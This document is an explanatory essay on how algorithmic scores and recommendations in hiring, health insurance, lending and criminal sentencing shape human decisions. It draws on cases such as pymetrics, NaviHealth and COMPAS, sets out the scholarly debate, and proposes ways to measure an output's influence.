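# Whether algorithmic outputs constrain or co-determine human decisions in hiring, healthcare and credit

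## How predictions enter decisions about jobs, care and loans

Employers, health insurers, hospitals and lenders use software to predict such things as whether an applicant would do well in a job, how many days a patient will need in a nursing home, or whether a borrower will repay. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US employers that screen or rank applicants by algorithm above 90%. Usually the software gives a member of staff an output, such as a score, ranking, recommendation or written summary, and the organisation maintains that the member of staff makes the decision. Whether they really do is harder to establish and varies from one process to the next.

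Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose clients send job applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. Each position drew an average of 2,404 applications. Recruiters see "recommend" or "do not recommend" for each applicant, or in some companies a red, yellow or green mark. About 42% of applications got the unfavourable label. The researchers count that label as a rejection, since nobody can read that many applications by hand, but the records include only the recommendations, not the employers' final decisions.

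The insurer's reviewer works with a prediction of how many days a patient will need care. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, NaviHealth's tool nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when, according to her medical notes, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars.

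A loan officer reviewing an application sees a credit score, a measure of the risk that the borrower will not repay. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that defaults became rarer as scores rose, in every major demographic group. The bank refuses most applicants who score below its cut-off, but the officer may be able to override the score. In the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, a low-side override means accepting an applicant whom the system would reject, and a high-side override means rejecting one whom it would accept.

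### From past data to a recommendation

Behind each of these outputs lies a chain of choices, most of which people made well before the applicant or patient appeared.

The predictions start with records of past cases. For each position, pymetrics compares the game results of at least 50 people who already hold the job with random profiles from its database. NaviHealth compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of 6 million earlier patients. Credit scores use the files that credit-reporting agencies keep.

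Someone must then choose a target, the quantity that the model will predict. A pymetrics model in effect predicts whether an applicant plays the assessment games like a current employee, which is different from whether the applicant would do the job well. Much depends on which employees the client picks as examples, a choice that Bommasani and colleagues describe as the client's main influence on the model. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on combining human judgement with models, calls the gap between the predicted stand-in and the outcome that matters "target variable bias". Predicting the stand-in more accurately does not close this gap. Forecasts of nursing-home stays have the same problem. A forecast based on the stays of similar patients lands near their average, and a biostatistician whom Ross and Herman consulted warned that the neediest patients would suffer as a result. In lending,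 the bank defines good and bad accounts, and the model ranks applicants by that definition, as the OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks) explains in its guidance.

The model uses the data and the target to compute a score for each new case. The score has no consequences until someone sets a cut-off, which should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, B the gain from treating a patient who has it, and C the harm from treating one who does not. Treatment does more good than harm on average when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is above C / (B + C). If the gain is four times the harm, the right cut-off is 0.2. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical version of this rule in 1975, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025)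 searched the later literature and found that people who set cut-offs in practice have generally not built on it.

Practitioners often choose a tool's cut-off by predictive performance alone. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) notes that they may set it to catch some minimum share of the true cases, regardless of how many flagged people staff can attend to. The paper proposes matching the cut-off to capacity instead. Pymetrics recommended a cut-off of 0.5 to the researchers. That would suit an employer that loses as much by interviewing a poor applicant as it gains by interviewing a good one, but only if the score were a true probability of success in the job, which it is not, given the target the tool predicts.

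The last step turns the score into what the person sees, which can discard much of the information in the score. If the screen shows only two labels, an applicant who scored 0.49 looks the same as one who scored 0.03.

### Where a person can act

The person who signs the decision controls only part of this chain. Others have chosen the examples, the target and the cut-off, and still others enter the data, which also leaves room for discretion. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, from 1997, describes a bank that helps one applicant improve their qualifications before anyone enters the data, but does not help another. The bank would have discriminated even though the model would treat the two applicants alike.

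Once the algorithm has produced an output, a person can look for further evidence, follow the output or depart from it. NaviHealth divided this stage between two people with different information and authority. A case manager assembled the medical records, ran the algorithm and either pressed for more care or recommended a denial. A physician reviewer then made the final decision.

Medicare patients can appeal a decision first to the insurer, then to an outside body and eventually to a judge. Walter won her appeal, but she had to spend down her life savings while she waited. The correction came a year late and was a poor substitute for a reviewer who could have decided otherwise on day 17.

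### Supplement, co-determine, constrain

An algorithmic output can affect which outcomes a person can still reach and how the person chooses among them, and these two effects have to be examined separately. The outcomes still within reach are the option set. This is easy to confuse with discretion, which is the authority to depart from what a rule or an output suggests. A recruiter may have discretion over all 2,404 applicants but no practical way to consider the thousand or so below the cut-off. A reviewer may be able to choose any outcome but pick the recommended one each time without much thought.

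An output *supplements* a decision when it adds evidence that the person weighs by their own criteria, and the person can still choose any outcome. It *co-determines* the decision when the output and the person together determine the outcome, and the output changes what the person notices or how they weigh it. It *constrains* the decision when it removes some options or makes them harder to choose. Organisations tend to describe their tools as supplements, but critical scholars of technology argue that many of these tools co-determine or constrain decisions.

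In emergency medicine, one risk score appears to serve as something close to a supplement to doctors' judgement. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score rates patients with gastrointestinal bleeding on nine items, and the recommended cut-off for admission to hospital is 2. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, grouped such patients by score and compared doctors' decisions with patients' outcomes. At most score levels, including those just above and just below the cut-off, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge helped predict which patients would come to harm. The doctors must have used information that the score lacked, perhaps from examining the patient. This is good evidence that they did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score did not influence their judgement, because a doctor can rely on both the score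 and other information.

A process can constrain and co-determine decisions at the same time, as NaviHealth's did if Ross and Herman's account is right. Internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Case managers could still recommend a longer stay, but the risk to their jobs constrained them even though no software blocked the choice. The projection also entered into people's judgement. Managers told care coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date, so the projection determined when anyone reassessed the patient. In Walter's case, some years before the 1% target, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate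 as a reason for asserting that she no longer met the coverage criteria.

NaviHealth denies that it used the tool to make coverage decisions, and a spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". That may well describe the software fairly, but an estimate becomes a constraint when managers discipline people for departing from it, and on this the internal documents are stronger evidence than the company's general statement. Ross and Herman also relied on former employees, some with grievances, and their reporting cannot establish how many denials would have been approvals if the prediction had been different, which journalists can rarely measure.

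### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

When several outcomes are open, a person's choice can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced power. The usual explanations are that people save effort where they can, trust the machine's analysis more than their own, and work less hard at a shared task.

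People also err in the other direction, rejecting advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a human. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, seems stronger in tasks that call for moral or emotional judgement, and people often forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a person's. In other experiments, people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice, so nobody should assume either tendency in a given workplace without checking.

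People may agree with an algorithm's output because it is right or because they reached the same view independently, so agreement alone does not show bias. Harmful agreement can also come from pressure at work. A case manager who believes that a patient needs two more weeks of care, but recommends a denial to keep their job, does not have automation bias, and training against it would not help. The cause is less clear for NaviHealth's physician reviewers. When staff complained that one of them kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Either too much trust in the algorithm or too many cases in a day could explain that behaviour.

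### Why organisations adopted prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules forecast human behaviour more accurately. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reconstructs the terms of the comparison. The question must have a small set of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The expert and the rule get the same data and are scored on their average success.

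Meehl's earliest example was a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who scored each man by giving him one point for each of 21 favourable factors. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. With a cut-off of ten points, the score was correct for 86% of the men it classed as safe and 51% of those it classed as likely violators. Two prison psychiatrists, who were allowed to answer "uncertain", were correct for 85% and 80% in the first category and 30% and 51% in the second. Later reviews had similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared mechanical and expert methods across 136 predictions. The mechanical method was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two were close in the rest.

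Recht argues that the way forecasts are scored nearly guarantees that a statistical rule will do at least as well as an expert with the same data. Suppose that a fraction q of people with identical recorded data reoffend, and that each forecast p is scored by its squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not. The average error in the group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast for anyone in the group is therefore q, whether a rule or an expert makes it, and a rule can estimate q from past cases as long as the future resembles them.

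An expert may know something that a statistical formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl granted the point but replied that one should then count how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) reports that the statistical advantage persisted even where clinicians had additional information. This seems to conflict with the finding on emergency doctors, but both can be true, since a person can have useful information and still weigh it badly overall.

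Meehl did not want to abolish clinicians, and his comparison does not settle how well a clinician and a formula perform together. He and two co-authors defined the statistical method in 1989 as one in which "the human judge is eliminated". Most employers, insurers and lenders have kept the judge and added the formula, so the combination needs its own evidence.

Many lenders had practical reasons to adopt credit scoring. The Federal Reserve credits it with large savings in time and cost. It also thinks scoring probably made lending more consistent and less open to prejudice, though direct evidence is limited because the method spread so long ago. Concern for consistency can also discourage loan officers from overriding the score. In 1997 an official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told American Banker that loan officers who override too often may apply lending criteria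 unevenly and unintentionally break fair-lending rules. He did not object to overrides made fairly and equally. Even so, a loan officer under such supervision must be ready to justify each override, but will seldom have to justify following the score.

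## What critics say predictions do to human judgement, and the replies

Critics of predictive tools think that a loan officer who can override a score, but must justify doing so every time, has less authority than it seems. Some doubt that anyone can predict what a person will do. Others worry about the official's freedom to decide, or about what an organisation owes the people it judges. A process can have one of these faults without the others, so each argument needs its own evidence.

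### Fixed categories and self-fulfilling predictions

Birhane (2021) makes the broadest objection in *Automating Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis in computer science. She argues that people keep changing through their dealings with others and with their surroundings, so no description of a person is ever complete. Following the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, she adds that any model of a complex system leaves out part of what makes it complex. Whoever builds a model therefore chooses what to keep according to their purpose. A portrait, a shop mannequin and a pig can each serve as a model of a human being for different purposes. Predictive models keep whatever was associated with success or failure in past records, and organisations then treat people accordingly. Birhane concludes that prediction forces ambiguous people into fixed categories, narrows what they can become and helps to create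 a future that resembles the past.

One of her examples is hiring. Employers tend to define a promising applicant by who succeeded before, so they are likely to overlook someone who would succeed in an unfamiliar way. Amazon built a hiring tool from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and abandoned it in 2018 after discovering that it discriminated against women.

Birhane does not oppose all prediction or classification. She grants that people have habits and that one may be able to forecast someone's general behaviour in a given setting, but she thinks it is impossible in principle to predict precisely what a particular person will do. An employer, however, needs only a forecast that is better than the alternatives. Birhane also cites evidence that even modest success is hard to achieve. When Salganik and colleagues had researchers use a rich dataset to predict how the lives of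 children from vulnerable families would turn out, the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. This is a good reason not to pay for a complicated model, but it does not show that a caseworker would have predicted better, and the reviews that followed Meehl's book suggest otherwise.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, reply to the idea that everyone is too different to predict. Anyone who makes a prediction, with or without a computer, compares the new case with similar past ones. If each applicant were unlike all others, an employer could learn nothing from experience and would have no basis for hiring anyone. Employers who don't use a model's categories usually rely on a recruiter's, which Kleinberg and colleagues expect to be less accurate and more open to bias.

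This seems right, but it does not address Birhane's claim that acting on a prediction changes what happens. One of Kleinberg and colleagues' own examples even supports her. Suppose women are less productive at a firm because it treats them badly. A model trained on the firm's records will predict low productivity for women, and will be accurate as long as the firm stays the same. The model cannot predict what would happen if the firm treated women better. If the firm stops hiring women, it will get no new evidence about them.

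Birhane borrows the term "performative prediction" from Perdomo and colleagues for forecasts that influence what they forecast. The influence can go either way. Police who patrol a place where a model predicts crime may record more offences there, or they may deter them. Similarly, a high-risk label is self-fulfilling if it makes a person more likely to reoffend than a low-risk label would have, and self-defeating if it makes them less likely to. A prediction may be accurate even if the label makes no difference, so accuracy alone is no evidence for Birhane's claim. Nobody can observe the same person under both labels, so the evidence has to come from comparing people who were alike in every relevant way except the label. Lending is a natural place to look because a refusal or a missed payment can enter the records that later lenders consult.

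Testing Birhane's claim about categories requires a different comparison, between reviewers who see the model's output and reviewers who judge the same cases without it. If she is right, those who see the output will give less weight to facts the model left out. Her argument is theoretical, and she does not report such a test.

### The comparison with bureaucracy

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, argues that a predictive model should meet the same standards as the organisational procedure it partly replaces. Employers, lenders and universities rarely let one person decide as they see fit. They write down criteria and divide the work among several people, partly to restrain each person's whims and prejudices. Because staff can still misapply the criteria, these organisations often give reasons for a decision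 and let people correct mistakes. The chapter therefore rejects a common defence of algorithms, that human minds are black boxes too. As the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg has argued, institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision-makers are hard to read and prone to error.

The chapter relies on a distinction by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two senses of "arbitrary". An official acts arbitrarily by applying a rule to one person and not to another in the same position. A rule can also be arbitrary because nobody has a good reason for it, even if it is applied consistently, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software is good at preventing inconsistency, but it applies a pointless rule as consistently as a sensible one.

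The other effects depend on what the organisation automates. Some arise without machine learning, when the organisation only turns an existing rule into code, such as one that rejects every applicant who lacks a required qualification. If the written policy is vague, programmers may decide what it means and so make policy without authority. The form will also have room only for facts that someone foresaw. In one assessment of whether disabled people qualified for a state-provided caregiver, the assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee.

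An organisation can train a model to imitate its staff's past decisions. This may even out differences between staff members, but the model can reach similar answers for worse reasons. For example, a model that marks essays may reward sophisticated vocabulary, which good writers tend to use, without checking whether the argument makes sense.

An organisation can also choose an outcome and use data to find which facts predict it, as lenders do with repayment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this predictive optimisation and see advantages in it. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that US housing authorities gave veterans priority over households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households seemed closer to the policy's basic aim. The authorities' reasons were hard to recover afterwards, whereas building a model would have required them to name a target. But a college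 that wants to weigh talent, need and unusual experience will struggle to fit all of them into one target. Most of the debate also shifts from how much each fact should count to what the model should predict.

Even a model with a well-chosen target may be too inaccurate. The models that child-protection agencies use to screen reports of abuse typically have an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8. This means that, given one child who will come to the predicted harm and one who will not, the model gives the first child the higher score 70% to 80% of the time. An agency may reasonably consider this an improvement, but that will be little comfort to a family it wrongly separates. The chapter leaves open how accurate a model must be before an agency may use it.

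The comparison with bureaucracy also supports the reply to critics that written rules and quotas constrained officials long before software did. For example, managers could have enforced much the same target as NaviHealth's 1% target for lengths of stay by using a printed table of average stays, and the threat of discipline would have constrained case managers just as well. The software may have worsened the problem by giving each patient a separate number, which looks more like an individual assessment than a table does, but the reporting does not isolate that effect.

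A predictive tool should be compared with the procedure it replaced, which was seldom a wise official free to use their own judgement. An investigator would need to know which outcomes staff could reach under the old procedure, what facts they could consider and how often they made exceptions. If a lender's old manual required loan officers to reject the same applicants and allowed no more exceptions than the new model does, the model has not constrained the officers further. They may still be badly constrained, and applicants may have lost the chance to hear a reason or correct an error.

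### Whether an algorithm is easier to inspect than a person

Kleinberg and colleagues go further and argue that algorithms can expose discrimination that human decision-makers would hide. People lie about why they rejected someone, and often they do not know why, because they constructed many of their reasons afterwards. In an eye-tracking study by the job-search company The Ladders, recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each résumé and 80% of that time on six items, including the applicant's name. The researchers could see where the recruiters looked, but not how they weighed what they saw.

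An algorithm can leave better records than a recruiter. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the program that scores applicants (the screener) from the program that builds it out of past data (the trainer). An investigator learns little from reading the code, but with the data and both programs can see what outcome the designers chose to predict and which facts they made available. The investigator can also rerun the screener with one detail about an applicant changed, which nobody can do with a recruiter's decision.

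This reply depends on the law making organisations store the data and the programs. Without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, change so quickly that their owners may keep no record of the version that dealt with a given person.

Kleinberg and colleagues also think algorithms could improve the decisions themselves. They report that, in New York, using a model to rank defendants by risk could in principle let courts jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. This estimate assumes that courts follow the ranking, so it is much less informative about judges who see a score and then decide for themselves.

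When a process combines human and algorithmic judgement, the authors point out that records can show each time a person overrode the algorithm. This is an advantage, but when a reviewer agrees with the output, the entry may look the same whether they studied the case for an hour or approved it at once. An investigator can therefore examine the algorithm and still not know how it affected the reviewer's judgement.

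In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi respond to two arguments for using algorithms in decisions. The "Awful Human Argument" is that machines decide better than flawed people, and the "Better Together Argument" is that people decide better with machines than without them. Against the first, they argue that algorithms do a different job from the one people were doing. A model may predict whether an offender will commit another crime, but it cannot settle how much that risk should count in the sentence, which is a moral question with no correct answer to check against. They worry that judges will focus on the quantified part of the decision and neglect the rest.

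They also suggest that inconsistency can limit the harm from prejudice. A prejudiced official affects a limited number of people and may not be prejudiced every day, whereas a biased model applies the same bias to everyone it scores. This argument is persuasive where a rejected person can try elsewhere and meet someone who judges differently, but it is weaker where the person has only one official to deal with. Kleinberg and colleagues could also fairly reply that a consistent bias is easier to find and correct.

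Solove and Matsumi dispute the "Better Together Argument" by citing experiments in which people overlooked an algorithm's errors or made the result less accurate by departing from its output, and they draw on Ben Green's criticism of rules that rely on human oversight. They also expect outside pressure, because staff who depart from an output will probably face suspicion and have to justify themselves at length. Solove and Matsumi do not measure this pressure, but NaviHealth's discipline and the bank supervisor's warning about frequent overrides are examples of it.

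Kleinberg and colleagues describe what investigators could learn if organisations kept proper records, while Solove and Matsumi doubt that a better score produces a better decision once a person has to use it. Both could be right about the same employer. Relying on the first argument requires checking that the employer stored the relevant versions of the model and its data, and that someone with access can test them. Relying on the second requires evidence that people who see a score give more weight to whatever it measures than people who do not.

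### Where discretion goes

The political scientist Michael Lipsky observed that police officers, social workers and teachers, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, in effect make policy when they adapt general rules to particular people. In 2019 Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein extended this idea to "street-level algorithms", such as those that remove YouTube videos or check the work of people who do small paid tasks online. As Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) summarise the argument in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, an official who meets an unforeseen case can consider the rule's purpose before deciding. An algorithm can only apply the boundary that its designers set or that it derived from earlier cases, and engineers can correct it only after it has made a mistake. The algorithm is therefore likely to mistreat people whose circumstances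 are new or unusual.

If the argument holds, predictions should be wrong more often for people who differ from those in the training data, and officials with discretion should do better on the same cases. The second part can't be assumed, because officials can treat unusual people badly too.

Pääkkönen and colleagues accept that algorithms are inflexible but point out that the theory applies mainly to systems that replace officials altogether. For other systems, they draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's 1964 study of French organisations, *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*. In one industrial monopoly, strict rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could decide how and when production resumed, which gave them a great deal of power over the factory. Crozier concluded that strict rules concentrate discretion among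 the people who control what rule-makers cannot predict. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect the same when an organisation introduces an algorithm.

They illustrate this with other researchers' fieldwork. Angèle Christin found that judges in US criminal courts often ignored, manipulated or openly criticised risk scores. Judges could do so because courts had little precedent for treating a score as evidence and people already regarded judges as the proper authority. In Los Angeles, Virginia Eubanks studied a system that ranked homeless people by their survey answers and matched them with housing. The ranking was automatic, but staff at different agencies recorded the answers differently, and an applicant's attitude could influence what staff wrote. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri studied platforms where software checks small online tasks and nobody can, in practice, override it. Workers shared information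 about which answers the software would accept. The job of judging what counted as good work had passed from the platforms' employees to the workers and their clients.

Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that in each case the algorithm and the people around it jointly produce the outcome. They selected the cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases show that discretion can survive automation but not how often it does. People also don't always exercise discretion at a useful stage. A staff member's choice of how to record a homeless person's answer may decide who gets a flat, yet nobody treats it as a decision that needs a reason. The bank that helped only one of two applicants before entering their data had moved its discretion to a similar stage.

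One could test a process by having several people enter the data for the same cases, then having several people make the final decision on the same completed files. If outcomes vary a good deal with who enters the data and hardly at all with who makes the final decision, that last step is mostly a formality, although the process still depends on human judgement.

### Respect for the people judged

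Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) argue in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* that an organisation can wrong someone by using an algorithmic output even if the output doesn't change the decision. They discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced for crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, although its developer had warned against using it for sentencing. Loomis may well have received the same sentence without it. Rubel and colleagues think that he was still entitled to understand how the court assessed him, and that the tool's secrecy denied him this.

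Their general argument starts from autonomy, the ability to form one's own values and live by them. Respecting autonomy requires organisations to treat people on terms they could reasonably accept. When their job or liberty depends on the result, people cannot reasonably accept a procedure that is unreliable or that holds things beyond their control against them. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, includes a question about how old a defendant was when their parents separated.

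Several of Rubel and colleagues' examples concern schools that used changes in pupils' test results to judge teachers. Washington, D.C., dismissed teachers with scores in roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% the next year. Yet the American Statistical Association reported that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' scores. In Houston, the vendor treated the formula as a trade secret and withheld it even from the school district. Teachers could not check their scores or find out how to improve them. The district refused to correct mistakes in a teacher's score because a new calculation would cost money and might change every other teacher's score. Rubel and colleagues argue that even after being dismissed, a teacher has a claim to understand what happened, whether or not this would help them win an appeal.

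Critics also complain that algorithms judge people as members of a group, which is how Loomis described his own treatment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, reply that even judgements that seem individual depend on comparisons with other people. An insurer that monitors how carefully someone drives still has to compare them with others who drove in a similar way. People who ask for individual treatment usually want the insurer to consider more of the relevant facts. This answers the complaint as an objection to prediction in general, but not when someone is judged on other people's work, because more facts about that work would not make the judgement fair. Tennessee's evaluation system, for example, scored teachers of art and physical education on school-wide results in subjects they did not teach. When their schools' results fell, one teacher lost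 a bonus and another lost her eligibility for tenure.

Rubel and colleagues also describe "agency laundering", in which someone with authority over a decision obscures their own responsibility by handing practical control to another person or a tool and crediting that person or tool with qualities such as neutrality. For example, a business owner who wants to dismiss older staff might hire a consultant who is certain to recommend it, and then point to the report. Rubel and colleagues accuse Houston of something similar, because it praised the rigour of its scores while using them to dismiss teachers for results they did not fully control.

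In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the judge had given independent reasons for the sentence, and it required future reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings about the tool's limits. Accepting the judge's reasons may be too generous, because they are weak evidence of what influenced him if, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue, people often do not know why they decide as they do. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača in which the warnings ordered by the court had no significant effect on participants' decisions. Judges may respond differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that such warnings keep their judgement independent.

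Rubel and colleagues concede that committees and bureaucracies can commit all the same wrongs. But they think algorithms often make these wrongs worse, because people tend to trust mathematics too much and hesitate to criticise what they do not understand, and because trade secrecy protects many of the tools from scrutiny.

The charges of disrespect and agency laundering require different evidence. Whether a procedure is disrespectful depends on its reliability, the facts it uses, what is at stake and what the affected person can find out, not on the size of the output effect. The output effect matters a great deal for agency laundering, because critics must show that the tool had practical control over the decision. An institution may shift blame to the tool, as when a school district blames its formula, or to a person, as when an insurer attributes a denial to its physician reviewer and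 may be concealing the formula's role.

### Does the output decide, share in the decision or inform it?

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing stronger and weaker claims about what an output does. The *strong thesis* is that the output determines the decision, so the outcome will be the same whoever signs. Alkhatib and Bernstein hold this about systems in which an algorithm has replaced the official. Rubel and colleagues make a similar claim about Houston, where a court determined that the scores were the sole basis for removing certain teachers. None of these authors defends the thesis for every process that includes a human reviewer. Birhane comes close when she writes of a "predetermined social reality", but her more careful claim is that prediction partly determines the world.

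That claim belongs with the *middle thesis*, that the output and the person together determine the decision. Pääkkönen and colleagues state this thesis most clearly, and Solove and Matsumi argue for a version in which the output changes what people pay attention to. If this happens at a health insurer, a reviewer who reads that a patient cannot dress herself will take the note less seriously after seeing a forecast that she should already be home.

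The *weak thesis* is that the output only informs the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this view when it said that COMPAS gave the judge "more complete information", and so did NaviHealth's spokesperson in calling the predicted stays estimates. The thesis holds only where the output supplements the reviewer's judgement. The output effect need not be zero, since useful information should change some decisions, so we cannot distinguish the weak thesis from the middle one by an output effect alone.

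Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who ask what standards a procedure should meet, do not need to choose among the three. Neither do Kleinberg and colleagues, who ask what a procedure's records can reveal.

Different theses can also be true of different people in the same process. If recruiters never open the applications that pymetrics marks "do not recommend", the strong thesis is true of those applicants. The weak thesis may still be true of the others, because a recruiter might interview them at length and judge them without thinking much about the label.

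## How to measure an output's effect on a decision

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the decision matches the output, is a poor measure of influence because people might have reached the same decisions without the tool. Anyone with ordinary records can calculate it, and both organisations and their critics rely on it. Organisations often report how frequently staff depart from the output to show that they think for themselves, while critics point out how rarely this happens.

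### Why the agreement rate misleads

Suppose that decisions in process A match the output in 90% of cases, and would match in 88% if nobody saw it. In process B they match in 75% of cases, and would match in 50% if nobody saw it. Showing the output raises agreement by only two percentage points in process A and by 25 in process B, although process A looks more automated. Agreement in process A may be high even without the output because the cases are easy, or because the vendor trained the model on the staff's past decisions.

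These differences can still understate the output's influence because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the output in process A changes staff decisions to match it in 7% of cases and to contradict it in 5%, agreement rises by two percentage points, although the output has changed 12% of the decisions.

Agreement can also be high by chance when one outcome is very common. If a tool recommends approval for 90% of applicants, and an officer who never sees its recommendations approves 90% at random, they will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

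### Three measures

The *output effect* is the chance of approval with a favourable output minus the chance with an unfavourable one, when similar cases are randomly assigned one or the other. Suppose a lender takes 200 similar applications and shows its officers a favourable output for a random half and an unfavourable output for the rest. If the officers approve 70 of the first hundred and 45 of the second, the estimated output effect is 25 percentage points, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 points. Random assignment matters because favourable outputs normally go mostly to stronger applicants, whom officers would approve more often anyway.

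*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on a field experiment in college admissions, uses the term "algorithmic sensitivity" for the same quantity. A value near zero means that changing the output hardly changes decisions, and a negative value means that people react against the output. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct decision, which is useful in hiring or admissions, where people disagree about what that is. Because it doesn't measure whether decisions are correct, a large output effect is not evidence of harm.

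When the person gives a number and not a yes or no, one can calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a nurse first estimates that a patient needs 30 more days of care, sees a forecast of 20 and settles on 24, the weight is (24 − 30) / (20 − 30) = 0.6, meaning she moved 60% of the way to the forecast. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the forecast equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close.

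Asking for a first estimate can also change the final one. A nurse who has just written down 30 days may feel committed to it, or may have read the file more carefully than usual. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, avoided this problem by using other people's estimates. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested if a court released them. Each participant judged 25 defendants from the same pool of 500, and only some participants saw a risk score. For each defendant, the average estimate from participants who hadn't seen the score was used as the first estimate, and the average from those who had was used as the final one. The score's average weight was 0.61, so participants relied on it somewhat more than on their own judgement.

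The experiment also provides a real example of agreement rates hiding a difference by race. Participants' estimates matched the score 40.8% of the time for both Black and white defendants. But when the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its weight was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

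The third measure is the *share of cases in which the tool removes an outcome from the decision-maker's options*. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter's screen lists only 600 of them, the recruiter cannot interview the other 40%. An investigator should then subtract the exclusions that the old procedure would have made. If a rule about qualifications would have excluded 250 of the same 400 people, the tool accounts for the other 150, or 15% of applicants. For the pymetrics records, the share would be about 42% if recruiters never opened an application with the unfavourable label, and lower if they opened some. An investigator would need a log of the files recruiters opened to find out, because the employer's policy doesn't show what they did in practice.

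An output effect can be misleading without this third figure. If the recruiter ignores the scores of the 600 applicants on the screen, an experiment that changes those scores will find an output effect of zero, even though the tool has already rejected 400 people. The investigator has to change the scores before the tool draws up the list, so that some applicants it would have rejected reach the recruiter.

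### Hiding, altering, comparing and recording

The most direct way to measure a tool's effect on decisions is to hide its output in a random selection of cases and compare the decisions made with and without it. This gives the effect of having the tool at all, which an organisation needs to know before buying it. The comparison is only fair if seeing the output in one case does not affect decisions in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes when this assumption fails, and shows that the way researchers assign cases to judges can make the effect look too small. For example, a judge who sees scores for half of her defendants may apply what she learns to the other half, which changes her decisions in both groups and shrinks the difference between them.

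Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding the output from some reviewers, but they then need many reviewers because people differ in how strict they are. A short trial may also miss changes in how people respond as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about measuring effects over repeated use.

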